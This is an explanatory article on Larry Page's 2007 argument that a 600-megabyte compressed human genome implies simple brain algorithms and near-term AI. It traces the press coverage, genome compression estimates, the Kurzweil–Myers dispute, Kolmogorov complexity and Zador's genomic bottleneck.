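# Larry Page's 2007 argument that a 600-megabyte genome means simple AI algorithms

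## What Larry Page said in February 2007, and how it was received

In February 2007, Google co-founder Larry Page told a meeting of scientists that human DNA is about 600 megabytes when compressed, smaller than a computer's operating system. He inferred that the brain's algorithms are probably not very complicated, that artificial intelligence (AI) would come mostly from a lot of computation, and that it was closer than people thought. The remarks took a minute or two of an hour-long lecture, and a clip of them was circulating again in 2026. Page was trying to use the size of the genome, which biologists can measure, to judge the difficulty of building AI, which nobody in 2007 knew how to measure.

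A genome is an organism's complete DNA sequence, and one copy of the human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each base pair is a position in the sequence that can take four values, so recording it takes at most two bits, or two yes-or-no choices. At eight million bits per megabyte, the whole sequence takes up at most about 750 megabytes. Lossless compression stores data in fewer bits while still allowing a program to recover the original exactly, so 600 megabytes is at least a plausible size for a compressed genome.

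A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or a program changes with experience. What it learns can be far larger than the algorithm itself. For example, a short set of rules for learning words could produce a vocabulary of tens of thousands, given enough speech to learn from. People aren't born knowing those words, so a small genome could show, at most, that the learning algorithm is small. It wouldn't show how much the brain has to learn afterwards.

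### The lecture

Page, then 33, gave a plenary lecture at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in San Francisco. Google's archive of executives' talks dates it to Friday 16 February 2007, and *Google Founder Tells AAAS Scientists They Need to Market Better* (2007) describes a packed hotel ballroom. A video of the lecture is now on the Google TechTalks channel.

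Page spoke mainly about how badly scientists marketed their work, and AI was a side matter. Near the top, Reuters' *Science needs entrepreneurs, Google founder says* (2007) quotes him telling scientists that plenty of people specialise in marketing, but "as far as I can tell, none of them work ...". He wanted scientists to spend part of their grants on publicity, take up leading roles in politics and put more of their research online. He also listed neglected ideas, which Eric Auchard described in the full Reuters report: computers driving cars (road accidents were killing 40,000 Americans a year), ultralight aircraft in place of some new roads in Africa, solar plants in the Nevada desert, and a grid to carry wind power around Europe and North Africa. Page thought many such projects failed because too few people tried them, and that technical obstacles mattered less. He made the same complaint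 about AI, saying that "very very few people are working on this".

Most of the coverage, including Auchard's report and The Register's *Larry Page unweaves the rainbow his coloured balls* (2007), left out what Page said about AI. That passage reached the public mainly through Stefanie Olsen's report for the technology site CNET News.com and a short video clip on the same site. The biochemist Larry Moran was angry about the lecture, but he was relying on the Reuters story, and his complaint in *Google Co-founder Shows His Ignorance* (2007) was that Page could not tell science from technology. Because most reports omitted the AI passage, the absence of any reported protest from the hall is weak evidence of what the biologists there thought of the 600-megabyte argument.

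### What he said and what the press printed

The fullest transcript of the passage is in James Bowery's *Google Founder* (2007), a message to the mailing list of the Hutter Prize, a contest in compressing text. Page first predicted that when AI happens, it will be "just a LOT of computation", and much less a matter of clever algorithms worked out on a whiteboard. What he called "my theory" was that a person's programming is their DNA, which is about 600 megabytes compressed, smaller than Linux or Windows. He said it is also the whole operating system and includes "booting up your brain, right? By definition." From this he concluded that the program "probably" isn't that complicated and that the overall computation "probably" matters more, though he called this "my guess".

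Transcripts of the remark differ. In Bowery's, Page calls the "program codes" uncomplicated, while another has "program algorithms". CNET and Dharmendra Modha, a researcher in brain-inspired computing at IBM, both took Page to mean the brain's algorithms, and Modha (2007) quoted the remark that way in *Google and AI* three days after the lecture. The difference is small, but it affects the weak point in the argument. "Codes" could mean the DNA itself, in which case Page was only repeating that the genome is short, whereas "algorithms" makes the remark a claim about how the brain works.

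The ending changed more. In the transcript Page says "I don't think its THAT far off as people think", which seems to combine two claims, that AI is not that far off and that it is not as far off as people think. The second is weaker, since it could be true of something fifty years away if most people expected it in a hundred, or never. CNET printed only the second claim and dropped "I don't think", making it "It's not as far off as people think." John Battelle, who had written a book about Google, gave a third wording in his blog post *Larry Page on AI*, with "as many people think".

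The press version also left out the sentences between the ending and Page's earlier statement that some people at Google "are really trying to build artificial intelligence". *Larry Page Speaks About Marketing Great Ideas* (2007), on an unofficial Google blog, is typical. The omission makes it sound as if Google had a team that was getting close, but the missing sentences in the transcript are about search engines.

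### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Human DNA, compressed, is about 600 megabytes, which is smaller than Linux or Windows.
2. DNA is a person's whole programming, including whatever boots up the brain.
3. So the brain's algorithms are probably not that complicated.
4. So AI will need a lot of computation more than it needs clever algorithms.
5. So AI may be nearer than people think.

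Page started from the claim that AI mainly needs computation and used DNA to support it. His only ground for treating DNA as the whole program was "by definition", and most of the objections in 2007 were to that step. The step from simple algorithms to computation as the main need also has a gap, because a simple algorithm can still take a long time to find, and Page gave no reason to think that anyone had found this one or was about to.

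Page's conclusion about timing depends less on the genome than a numbered list makes it appear. Just before stating it, he said Google was "working incrementally closer" to AI through search, and he gave no date.

Although his argument began with brains, Page defined AI in terms of search, as a machine that could take any query and return the perfect answer. It would draw on everything on the web, which he thought "a pretty close approximation", presumably to everything people know. He had held this view for years. In an October 2000 interview that Fortune (2025) revisited, he called AI "the ultimate version of Google". At a company conference in London in May 2006, he said search was perhaps 5 percent of the way to an engine that "can understand anything", in remarks that the writer Nicholas Carr discussed in Rough Type's *Inside the Google mind*. A machine that answers queries has no body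 or childhood and needs only some of a human brain's abilities. If that was the target, the size of the genome overstates the information needed, because the same 600 megabytes also have to specify the rest of the body. But the genome contains none of the knowledge that the web was to supply.

### Older versions of the idea

Alan Turing made much of this argument in 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he proposed that programmers write a "child machine" and educate it, instead of trying to simulate an adult mind. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped there was so little mechanism that programming it would be easy. He compared the machine's initial structure to hereditary material. He could not estimate its size by counting base pairs, because James Watson and Francis Crick did not publish the structure of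 DNA until 1953. But he wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion bits of storage to do well at his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. That is 125 megabytes, about a fifth of Page's figure, and Turing meant it to cover what the machine had learned as well as its initial program.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and forecaster, had already made the genome argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the genome's roughly 800 million bytes could be compressed to between 30 and 100 million, because so much of the sequence repeats. He argued that the brain's design therefore has a level of complexity that engineers can manage, and that the far greater amount of information in an adult brain comes from its interactions with the world. Kurzweil expected people to work out the design by scanning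 and reverse-engineering the brain, and he gave 2029 as the year a machine could pass for human in conversation. Page's version relied on computers but not on reverse-engineering the brain. The biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil's version in 2010.

The idea was also circulating among programmers. After reading the CNET report, the blogger Dennis Gorelik pointed out that he had written more than three years earlier that many software projects were already more complex than human DNA. Page's contribution was mostly his position as co-founder and co-president of a company that owned an enormous number of computers and, by his account, had people working on the problem.

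### The first reactions

Page had a sympathetic audience on the Hutter Prize list, since the contest rests on the idea that compressing text well takes something like understanding it. Matt Mahoney, who ran a related benchmark, tended to agree with him. Mahoney wrote that Google had the money, brains, computing power and motive, and asked why the company would not use brute force if it could make up for inefficient methods. He gave the example of a program that has to judge whether a sentence makes sense, which could either analyse the grammar and meaning or look for the same run of words in a large body of text. Exact matches become unlikely beyond about three words with a gigabyte of text, and beyond about five with ten terabytes.

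Those figures seem to count against this kind of brute force, since ten thousand times as much text adds only two more words. Bowery replied that looking things up in huge tables would never give Page's "perfect answer" unless a compact theory of the text had generated the tables. Mahoney had made a similar point in what is probably the most useful remark in the thread, that it is easier to program a learner and train it than to program the knowledge directly. Page had left out this distinction between a learner and its knowledge. It strengthens his case, because a short genome is much more plausible as the source of a learner than as the source of everything an adult knows.

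Bowery also thought that people are programmed first by genes and then by words, with the culture that words carry. He was arguing about the rules of the contest, but if he was right, DNA is not a person's "whole operating system". A defender of Page could answer that culture is data for the learner, and that the web contains a lot of it.

Gorelik (2007), in *Larry Page talks about AI*, thought Page had if anything been too cautious, since perhaps only a tenth of human DNA has to do with the brain. The sharpest exchange took place in the comments under that post, where a commenter who claimed training as a microbiologist reduced the argument to four lines: human DNA is simple, DNA programs the brain, humans are intelligent, therefore AI is simple. The commenter rejected the claim that DNA programs the brain, arguing that a DNA sequence does not by itself give the shape of the protein made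 from it, or how thousands of proteins will interact inside a cell, let alone how the cells of a nervous system will. The commenter also asked whether a human genome would work in a frog's egg.

Gorelik answered that people reliably grow two legs and two ears, so DNA must somehow determine the structure, and that his critic was confusing what is complex with what is hard to understand. The compiled code of Windows XP is very hard to turn back into readable code, but other people can still write an operating system. Gorelik seems right about that, since Page proposed only to use the genome's length as a gauge, not to decode it. But Gorelik did not answer the objection about the frog's egg, which is a real difficulty. DNA works only inside a suitable living cell, and the 600-megabyte figure leaves out whatever the cell contributes.

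Another reader there wondered why the supercomputers of the day were not more intelligent if computing power mattered so much. This misses Page's claim that the algorithms are simple, because somebody still has to write even a simple algorithm.

Readers of Battelle's blog were split roughly evenly. One had predicted that Google would pass Turing's test by 2013 and now wondered whether that was too pessimistic. Another replied that AI had always been five or ten years off and always would be. Someone asked how Page had arrived at his number and was told that he was probably counting some three billion nucleotide pairs, and that his figure was probably too high because much of the DNA carries no useful information. The strongest objection was that DNA helps build the brain, along with many other cues during development, but is not the program that runs the mind afterwards. Page's phrase about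 "booting up your brain" obscures this difference. A program that starts a computer can be tiny compared with what the computer then runs.

There was also a joke that, if the comparison with Windows holds, either the programmer of human beings is much better than the thousands who wrote Windows, or the hardware is much better than Intel's, or both. It reflects the same doubt about the cell, because a file's size means little until one knows what machine will read it.

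Ben Goertzel was an AI researcher who ran Novamente, a small company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think as broadly as people do. He gave a talk at Google at the end of May 2007, and in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, written that week, he described how Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had introduced him. Norvig said that Page had asked him whether they shouldn't be doing something about strong AI. Norvig had then extended the dates in the project-planning software and entered human-level intelligence for 2030. Within an hour, somebody had added a Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

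Goertzel was quoting from memory, and it was a joke. He had a rival company and admitted that Google's lack of interest suited him. Still, he had looked for signs of a serious AGI effort at Google and found none, which is hard to reconcile with Page telling the AAAS that people there were "really trying". The most likely explanation is that the two men meant different things by AI, since Google was certainly working on learning systems for search. Goertzel guessed that if Google ever had an AGI, the company would have bought it. Beyond staffing, he objected to Google's approach because he thought AGI was "a deep conceptual problem", which good programmers with masses of data would not solve until somebody understood how thinking works.

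## How much information the human genome holds

Page gave no source for his 600 megabytes (MB), but it is close to the smallest size to which published software could compress the human genome in 2007. That figure covers the whole DNA sequence, though, most of which probably does little or nothing for the organism. Estimates put the part that natural selection preserves at roughly 60 to 85 MB.

### From base pairs to megabytes

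One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs and takes up about 775 MB at two bits per base pair. Pratas and Pinho, in *JARVIS2*, used the exact count for the first complete sequence, 3,117,292,120 bases, and got 779 MB. Page's 600 MB is 4.8 billion bits, or about 1.55 bits per base, so he was assuming that compression reduces the size by a little over a fifth.

In 2007, geneticists were working with about 2.8 billion bases, because sequencing machines could not read some 8 percent of the genome. The complete sequence added nearly 200 million base pairs, according to UC Santa Cruz (2022). Storing 2.8 billion bases in 600 MB allows about 1.7 bits per base, which requires less compression than fitting the complete genome into the same space.

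Other figures are much larger. Text files use a whole byte to store each base as a letter, so *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020) puts the naive size at about 3 gigabytes (GB). Most cells also carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent. In Weird Things' *whoops, ray manages to do it again…*, a critic of Kurzweil counted both copies at two bytes per base and got about 12 GB, then added a correction in August 2010. The second copy adds very little information, since it is nearly identical to the first and a program can store it as a list of differences.

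### Why DNA compresses so little

DNA compressors work largely by predicting each base from the ones already read. A base to which the program gave probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits to store. If it has no basis for a prediction, the program gives each of the four bases a probability of a quarter, and the next base takes the full two bits.

A month after Page's lecture, Cao, Dix and colleagues presented a program called XM in *A Simple Statistical Algorithm for Biological Sequence Compression*. XM combines many simple predictors and weights each by how accurate it has recently been. Most of the compression comes from predictors that treat the current stretch as a copy of an earlier one. If such a predictor got 17 of the last 20 bases right, it gives its next guess a probability of 18/22. Encoding the next base then takes about 0.3 bits if the guess is right and about 4 bits if it is wrong,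 compared with 2 bits without prediction.

Wrong guesses are common because the repeats in DNA are mostly inexact. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 55 percent of the human genome is repeated sequence, but mutations have altered most of the copies. The Alu family, for example, consists of stretches about 300 bases long, and each copy is only about 87 percent similar to the family's typical sequence. Two copies that mutated independently would agree at only about 76 percent of positions, so encoding one by predicting it from the other would still take nearly 1.2 bits per base.

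The rest of the genome is almost as hard to compress as a random sequence. David Loewenstern and Peter Yianilos reported in *Significantly lower entropy estimates for natural DNA sequences* (1999) that conventional methods needed 1.90 bits per base. If all the repeats compressed as well as Alu and everything else took 1.90 bits per base, the whole genome would average about 1.5. This estimate is rough, since many repeats are older and more altered than Alu, while a good compressor can combine evidence from many copies, but it is close to what real programs achieve.

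Korodi and Tabus (2005), in *An Efficient Normalized Maximum Likelihood Algorithm for DNA Sequence Compression*, compressed the entire human genome to 1.66 bits per base. That is about 590 MB for 2.83 billion bases, or 620 MB for a round three billion. Pinho, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *On the Representability of Complete Genomes by Multiple Competing Finite-Context (Markov) Models*, ran several methods on a version of the genome from April 2003. Their own mixture of models reached 1.695 bits per base, or 600 MB, the figure Page gave in 2007. The XM method compressed the genome most, to 1.618 bits per base or 573 MB, and took 36 hours.

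Progress since then has been modest. Pratas and Pinho reached 1.395 bits per base on the complete sequence in 2023, and Sousa, Pinho and Pratas (2024), in *JARVIS3*, compressed it to about 539 MB, or 1.38 bits per base. The improvement over 2007 is somewhat smaller than it looks, because much of the newly read DNA is highly repetitive and therefore easier to compress. General-purpose programs still do badly. The common compressor gzip produces a file larger than the 779 MB needed to store each base in two bits.

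So far, AI models have not made the compressed genome much smaller. *DNA Compression with Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model, trained on DNA instead of text, that reaches 1.47 bits per base and comes fourth in the same benchmark. At that rate the genome takes up about 573 MB, but anyone decompressing the file would also need the model. vojtam's *DNAGPT2* lists the model at about 86 million parameters, which take up 172 MB even at two bytes each.

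So Page's number was right for 2007, and it is about 10 percent too high now.

### Kurzweil's 50 megabytes

In his 2010 reply to critics, Kurzweil put the genome at about 50 million bytes "after lossless compression", again because of the repeats. That is 0.13 bits per base, and the best published compression result is more than ten times as large.

Better software is unlikely to close the gap. Even if every repeat were exact and took no space to store, the other 45 percent of the genome would still take about 350 MB at two bits per base. Nobody can prove that a shorter description is impossible, but the mutations that have built up in unused DNA are largely random, and random changes don't compress.

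A human genome can fit in a much smaller file if the recipient already has another human genome. People differ from one another at less than 1 percent of positions, so the file only has to list the differences. Two methods rely on this: UC Irvine's *DNAzip* stores the genome of James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, in about 4 MB, and a method described in Stanford Engineering's *Making personalized medicine practical* needed only 2.5 MB. These figures don't help Kurzweil, who needed the size of the whole genome. Szewczyk and Rahmann (2026), in *Hecate*, explain that research has shifted towards reference-based compression because of the "rigid and disappointing bounds" on methods that work without a reference.

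Kurzweil's figure of 50 MB makes more sense as an estimate of the functional part of the genome, and he seems to have mislabeled it. At two bits per base, it would cover 200 million bases, or about 6.5 percent of the total, which is near the estimates biologists have reached by other means.

### How much of the sequence matters

A compressor has to reproduce every base, including those with no function. If a mutation changes a base in unused DNA, the compressor must record the new base and the file gets longer, even though the organism is no different. Functional information covers only the positions where at least some changes would affect how the organism develops or survives.

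In *Lost in translation*, Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019) give the genome's capacity as about six billion bits, roughly that of an old compact disc, and call it implausible that every position is functional and matters to the brain. In *GeneZip*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues put the DNA that codes for proteins at about 2 percent of the genome, or 16 MB. Counting only that DNA would underestimate the genome's functional information, because other stretches control when and where genes are active.

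Natural selection offers a broader test. If changes to a position tend to harm the organism, selection removes them, and the position differs less between species than it would from mutation alone. Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford used this approach in 2014 and estimated that 8.2 percent of the human genome is under such selection (range 7.1 to 9.2 percent). That is about 254 million bases, or 64 MB. In 2023 the Zoonomia project, which compared 240 species of mammals, estimated the total to be at least 332 million bases (10.7 percent), or 83 MB.

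Compression would not reduce these figures much. Loewenstern and Yianilos found that the coding parts of human genes need between 1.84 and 1.92 bits per base, so the useful DNA is, if anything, harder to compress than the rest. The megabyte figures are still approximate. They may be too high, because some positions work equally well with either of two bases and so carry less than two bits of functional information, or too low, because comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently in human evolution.

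ENCODE, a large international project to catalogue the working parts of the genome, produced a much higher number. In 2012 its researchers announced that they had assigned "biochemical functions" to 80 percent of the genome, which would be 620 MB. They counted a stretch of DNA if, in at least one type of cell, it was copied into RNA, had a protein attached to it, or showed certain other chemical signs of activity.

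Dan Graur and other evolutionary biologists objected that such activity can occur without serving a function. Proteins bind to some random DNA, and cells copy a lot of DNA they never use. An onion also has about five times as much DNA as a human and presumably doesn't need the extra. Graur argued in 2017 that if most of the genome were functional, each generation would suffer so many harmful mutations that people would need an implausible number of children to sustain the population. He put the functional share at no more than a quarter, though other geneticists have disputed that calculation.

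ENCODE researchers wrote in 2014 that biochemical, genetic and evolutionary methods measure different things, and that none of them alone can establish how much of the genome is functional. Estimates based on natural selection are the better guide for Page's argument, because he wanted to know how much design the genome contains, and DNA that could change without consequence contains very little.

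The figure would be more useful if it covered only the part of the genome that concerns the brain, but there is no clean fraction to take. Gorelik, the blogger who thought Page too cautious, suggested a tenth. The Allen Institute's atlas of the mouse brain, published in January 2007, showed that about 80 percent of genes are active there. Most of those genes are also active elsewhere, since neurons, like other cells, have to make energy and repair themselves. A count of all the DNA a brain needs would include most of the functional genome, while a count of the DNA used only by the brain would be much smaller but would omit genes that help wire the brain and also do other jobs in the body. An AI builder would want to keep the wiring instructions and drop the cell maintenance, but nobody knows how to divide the genome that way.

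### Is it smaller than Linux or Windows?

Page's 600 MB figure for the genome was well below the size of Windows Vista, which Microsoft had put on sale to the public 17 days before the lecture. Microsoft told buyers to have 15 GB of free disk space, and the installation disc alone held about 2.5 GB. The older Windows XP, which most people were still using, came on a single CD with around 600 MB of files, about the same as Page's figure for the genome.

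Whether the genome is "smaller than Linux" depends on what one means by Linux:

- **A full distribution:** true. Fedora Core 6, from October 2006, filled more than 3 GB of a DVD. Ubuntu 6.10 fitted on one CD of about 700 MB, so there the genome wins only narrowly.
- **A minimal system:** false. Damn Small Linux kept to a limit of 50 MB and included a graphical desktop and a web browser.
- **The kernel alone:** false. This is the core program that manages the hardware, and the name "Linux" strictly belongs to it. The source code of version 2.6.20, from February 2007, compressed to a little over 40 MB.

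Page compared a compressed genome with operating systems, so the fair comparison is with compressed installation discs, which are much closer to the genome in size than installed systems are. The functional part of the genome alone would take up 64 to 83 MB, far less than Ubuntu or Windows XP but still more than the Linux kernel or Damn Small Linux.

The bigger problem is that installed size is a poor measure of a program's complexity. Vista's 15 GB included fonts, pictures, sounds, spare copies of system files, and drivers for thousands of devices that any given buyer didn't own. A Linux distribution came with an office suite and games. Removing all of that would make the system far smaller without making its central parts any simpler. Thousands of programmers had worked on the 40 MB Linux kernel for more than 15 years.

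These are the main figures for the genome, with one megabyte equal to a million bytes:

| Size | What it measures | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 775–779 MB | One copy at two bits per base | Pratas and Pinho, as a baseline |
| 620 MB | The 80 percent with biochemical activity | ENCODE, 2012 (as a percentage) |
| 600 MB | The whole sequence after lossless compression | Page, 2007 |
| 539 MB | The whole sequence in the best benchmark result | Sousa and colleagues |
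| 64–83 MB | Bases that selection preserves, at two bits each | Converted from Rands and colleagues, and Zoonomia |
| 50 MB | Supposedly the whole sequence, more plausibly the functional part | Kurzweil, 2010 |
| 4 MB | One person's differences from a reference genome | UC Irvine |

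## Whether a small genome means a simple brain: the dispute since 2010

There is little record of biologists responding to Page's argument in 2007. Kurzweil's version drew a furious response in August 2010, after he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. According to a press report, he took his figure of 50 million bytes for the compressed genome, assigned about half to the brain, and converted those 25 million bytes into a million lines of code. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who builds computer models of the brain, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a brain.

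The 50 MB figure is doubtful, and Kurzweil's conversion into lines of code is also wrong. Twenty-five bytes is a reasonable length for a line of code as typed, but he was counting compressed bytes. The Linux kernel of February 2007 had about eight million lines and compressed to a little over 40 MB, or roughly five bytes a line. At that rate, 25 MB would be about five million lines. Kurzweil could have accepted this correction, since he was arguing against people who thought the brain would take trillions of lines.

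### The exchange with Myers

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, rejected the premise that the genome contains the brain's design. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. He described the genome as a collection of molecular tools, with conditional logic that makes cells respond to their surroundings, and argued that the brain emerges as a few hundred billion cells interact.

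One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids with a role in the brain. He said Kurzweil would reduce it to about 12 bytes, although biologists had to find out what it does by experiment, changing one protein and measuring what happened to others. The 12-byte figure is unfair to Kurzweil. Myers seems to have divided 184 by 16, because Kurzweil shrank the whole genome by that factor (from 800 million bytes to 50 million), but most of that saving was supposed to come from repeats, which a single gene mostly lacks. At two bits per base, the sequence for RHEB takes 138 bytes. Still, Myers was right that nobody could work out what a protein does from its sequence. He predicted that no computer would derive a complete account of an unknown protein's functions that way by 2020, and none did.

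Kurzweil replied that Myers had mistaken the purpose of the estimate. He had used the genome only to set a limit on how much information the brain could contain before it interacted with its environment. He expected researchers to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades (the press report had said one) by studying the brain itself, and was not proposing to build one by decoding DNA. He also pointed to repetition in the brain, such as a module of four types of neuron that occurs about ten billion times in the cerebellum, a region involved in skilled movement.

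Myers had wrongly accused Kurzweil of being unaware of the problem of development. In *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, an earlier essay on Edge, Kurzweil had estimated that a list of the brain's connections would hold a million times more information than the genome. He explained that the genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves.

Myers's second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, has a better argument. If a seed of information starts a process, and later interactions keep adding information, then the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems, games and Microsoft Word must need very little information. Even a perfect emulator of the chip, he argued, would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

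The analogy fits an adult brain fairly well, since most of what an adult knows came from outside, but it fits a newborn's brain much less well. Programmers wrote the software that runs on Intel's chips, and Myers did not identify a comparable outside source for the wiring a baby is born with. The analogy also does little to weaken Page's argument, because he expected the web to supply what a person would learn.

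Steven Novella, a neurologist, reviewed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) and agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil, though he thought Myers was too harsh. His main objection was that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted that Kurzweil could describe one module and then say "repeat a billion times", because each copy connects differently to the rest of the brain and the body. He conceded that Kurzweil might be right about the primary visual cortex, where neurons form something like a grid.

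Novella is right about the biology, but it matters how specific the input has to be. Children in Lagos and Tokyo see different streets and hear different languages, yet nearly all of them develop a working visual cortex and learn to talk. If almost any normal environment is enough, the environment contributes very little of the design these brains share. An AI builder would still have to provide something to look at and someone to listen to, but that doesn't take many lines of code.

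### Counting the decoder

Kurzweil called his estimate an argument from information theory, and Myers answered that he understood the theory better than Kurzweil did. The relevant quantity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object in a given programming language. The choice of language changes the answer by at most an additive constant. To run a program written for machine V on machine U, one puts an interpreter in front of it, so the shortest program for U can't be longer than the shortest program for V plus the interpreter. Roos, in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, gives the proof in a few lines. For any object *x*,

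K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on *x*.

To apply this to the brain, treat a fertilised egg in a womb as machine V, which takes a genome as its program and produces a newborn. Machine U is an ordinary computer. The interpreter is then a simulator of the egg cell, the womb, and as much physics and chemistry as development requires. So

K(newborn brain) ≤ length of the genome + *c*.

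Kurzweil and Page were right that development, however intricate, creates no new algorithmic information as long as it follows fixed rules. A program can reproduce the result by starting from the same genome and applying the same rules. This is true even though cells act on one another, because the program simulates those interactions too.

Chance complicates the argument because development does not follow fixed rules exactly. Even identical twins have brains that differ in their fine wiring, and a program for one particular newborn's brain would have to include a record of all those accidents. Myers similarly said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake, and that the genome does not specify the differences. But if any healthy newborn brain will do, the program can use a random-number generator, which takes a few lines. If every healthy brain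 has different accidents, a builder needs only the right kind of variety.

The limit for an adult brain also has to include what the person has learned, so Myers's claim that information keeps being added is correct for adults. Kurzweil's claim was about the brain before that learning takes place.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the size of *c*. A short message can encode something enormous if the decoder is large enough. For example, a machine with the whole of Wikipedia built in could print it on receiving a single bit, even though Wikipedia contains far more than one bit of information. Until someone can estimate how much information the cell, the womb and the physics contribute, the theorem does not give a limit in megabytes.

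There are some reasons to expect *c* to be modest. The basic laws behind chemistry take up little space. Most of the machinery in an egg cell consists of proteins that the genome itself encodes, and the known forms of inheritance outside DNA carry much less information than DNA does. Brains have also changed enormously since the first animals, while the laws of physics have not, which suggests that the information that makes a brain human is in the genome. This last argument seems good for the differences between species, but it does not apply to what all animal cells share. It seems more likely than not that the genome accounts for most of a newborn brain's design, but that is a judgment about biology, which the theorem does not establish.

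Programmers were arguing about the question online within days of Myers's first post. One thought DNA length was an obvious rough estimate for the size of a heavily compressed AGI program, as it had apparently seemed to Larry Page. This programmer blamed a clash of cultures, in which biologists turn to the details of proteins while computer scientists ask where any extra information could come from. The programmer also thought Kurzweil had made things worse by mentioning the estimate while discussing how to copy the human brain, which led people to think he meant to use DNA as source code. Page avoided that confusion because he never proposed to copy a brain.

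Others in the discussion thought they could learn almost nothing about computer code from the estimate. A defender replied that if an idea takes 12 seconds to say in English, 12 seconds is a sensible first guess for Swahili, even for someone who knows no Swahili. A sceptic answered that human languages resemble one another because people with similar brains and concerns use them, and that nobody would make the same guess about translating an English sentence into the programming language C. The sceptic's argument seems stronger. Multiplying large numbers takes a few lines of code and is very rare in nature, while growing new neurons is routine in nature and hard to program, so the code could be much shorter or much longer than the genome's size suggests.

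### Short, cheap to run and easy to find

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure running time. Even if *c* is small and a program of about 600 MB would produce a newborn's brain, the program would be useless in practice, because it would work by simulating nine months of chemistry in a growing fetus, which is far beyond any computer.

A program may need to be longer in order to run fast enough to be useful. The physics of protein folding can be stated briefly but takes enormous computing time to simulate. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that largely solved the prediction of protein shapes in 2020, avoids the simulation by using roughly 90 million learned parameters. At four bytes each, those take up about 360 MB, more than half of Page's figure for the genome. But an AI does not have to reproduce a brain, so the shortest practical program could also be much smaller than the genome.

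Length is also a poor guide to how hard a program is to find. A 600 MB file has 4.8 billion bits, so there are 2 to the power 4.8 billion possible files of that size, a number with about 1.4 billion digits. Kurzweil's much smaller figure of 25 MB still allows 2 to the power 200 million files, a number with about 60 million digits. Trying files at random would be hopeless at either size.

Training a neural network, however, uses feedback, since each small change to the weights makes the errors slightly larger or smaller. A lock with 100 dials of ten digits each shows how much feedback can help. Opening it blindly could take 10^100 attempts, but 1,000 are enough if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a network with 636,010 parameters to read handwritten digits. At 32 bits each,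 those parameters have 2 to the power 20 million possible settings, and training found one that was about 98 percent accurate after some 20 passes through the examples. Finding a good setting is also easier because a vast number of them work about equally well.

So neither the counts nor the small genome shows how far off AI is. That depends on whether a partly correct design performs slightly better than a wrong one, since small improvements could then guide a search. Page did not address this. It also supports Myers's doubts about the timescale better than his own argument did. Even if a million lines of code were enough, Kurzweil gave no argument that anyone could find the right million within twenty years.

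### The genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) asked what kind of brain design evolution could have fit in so small a genome. He called the mismatch between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or some 10^14 in total. Specifying which of the 10^11 neurons a connection reaches takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so the full list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. At two bits per base, the genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, some 600,000 times less. For the cortex alone, Shuvaev and colleagues give round figures of 10^9 bits in the genome and at least 10^15 for the connections.

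The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could hold a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons. The table takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome has room for 200 million. The human genome is too small for such a table and can only contain rules for wiring, but short rules can wire very large networks. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Such rules can explain the missing factor of 600,000, which is close to the million that Kurzweil had given in his Edge essay.

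Zador went on to argue that much of what animals can do comes from evolved wiring, and comparatively little from clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Learning builds on this wiring. Rats, for example, are born with a tendency to form a mental map of their surroundings but have to learn each particular place.

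This partly supports Page's prediction, which Modha had quoted, that AI would need computation more than cleverness, since Zador also doubted that brains depend on a brilliant undiscovered learning algorithm. But Page inferred that the brain's program is simple, while on Zador's account it may be short and still very complicated. The amount of DNA that selection preserves, 64 to 83 MB, is consistent with either one simple learning rule and a great deal of cell maintenance or hundreds of thousands of special-purpose wiring instructions.

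Zador also counts evolution as part of the computation behind the brain. He describes it as an outer loop that improves the brain's wiring over generations, and learning as an inner loop within one lifetime. The outer loop ran for hundreds of millions of years on quadrillions of animals, and the genome is small because it holds only the results. Engineers who start with a randomly wired network have to do the work of both loops, and Zador suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for their training method. Page may have been more right about the need for a lot of computation than his argument implied, because the genome's length doesn't measure the computation that produced it.

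The argument is weakest for humans, who probably spend more time learning than any other animal, as Zador acknowledged. He also thought that scaling up the methods of 2019 would not match even the abilities of a mouse, and that networks could not approach a four-year-old's language or reasoning. Language models have since surpassed four-year-olds in both, without the kind of innate wiring he recommended.

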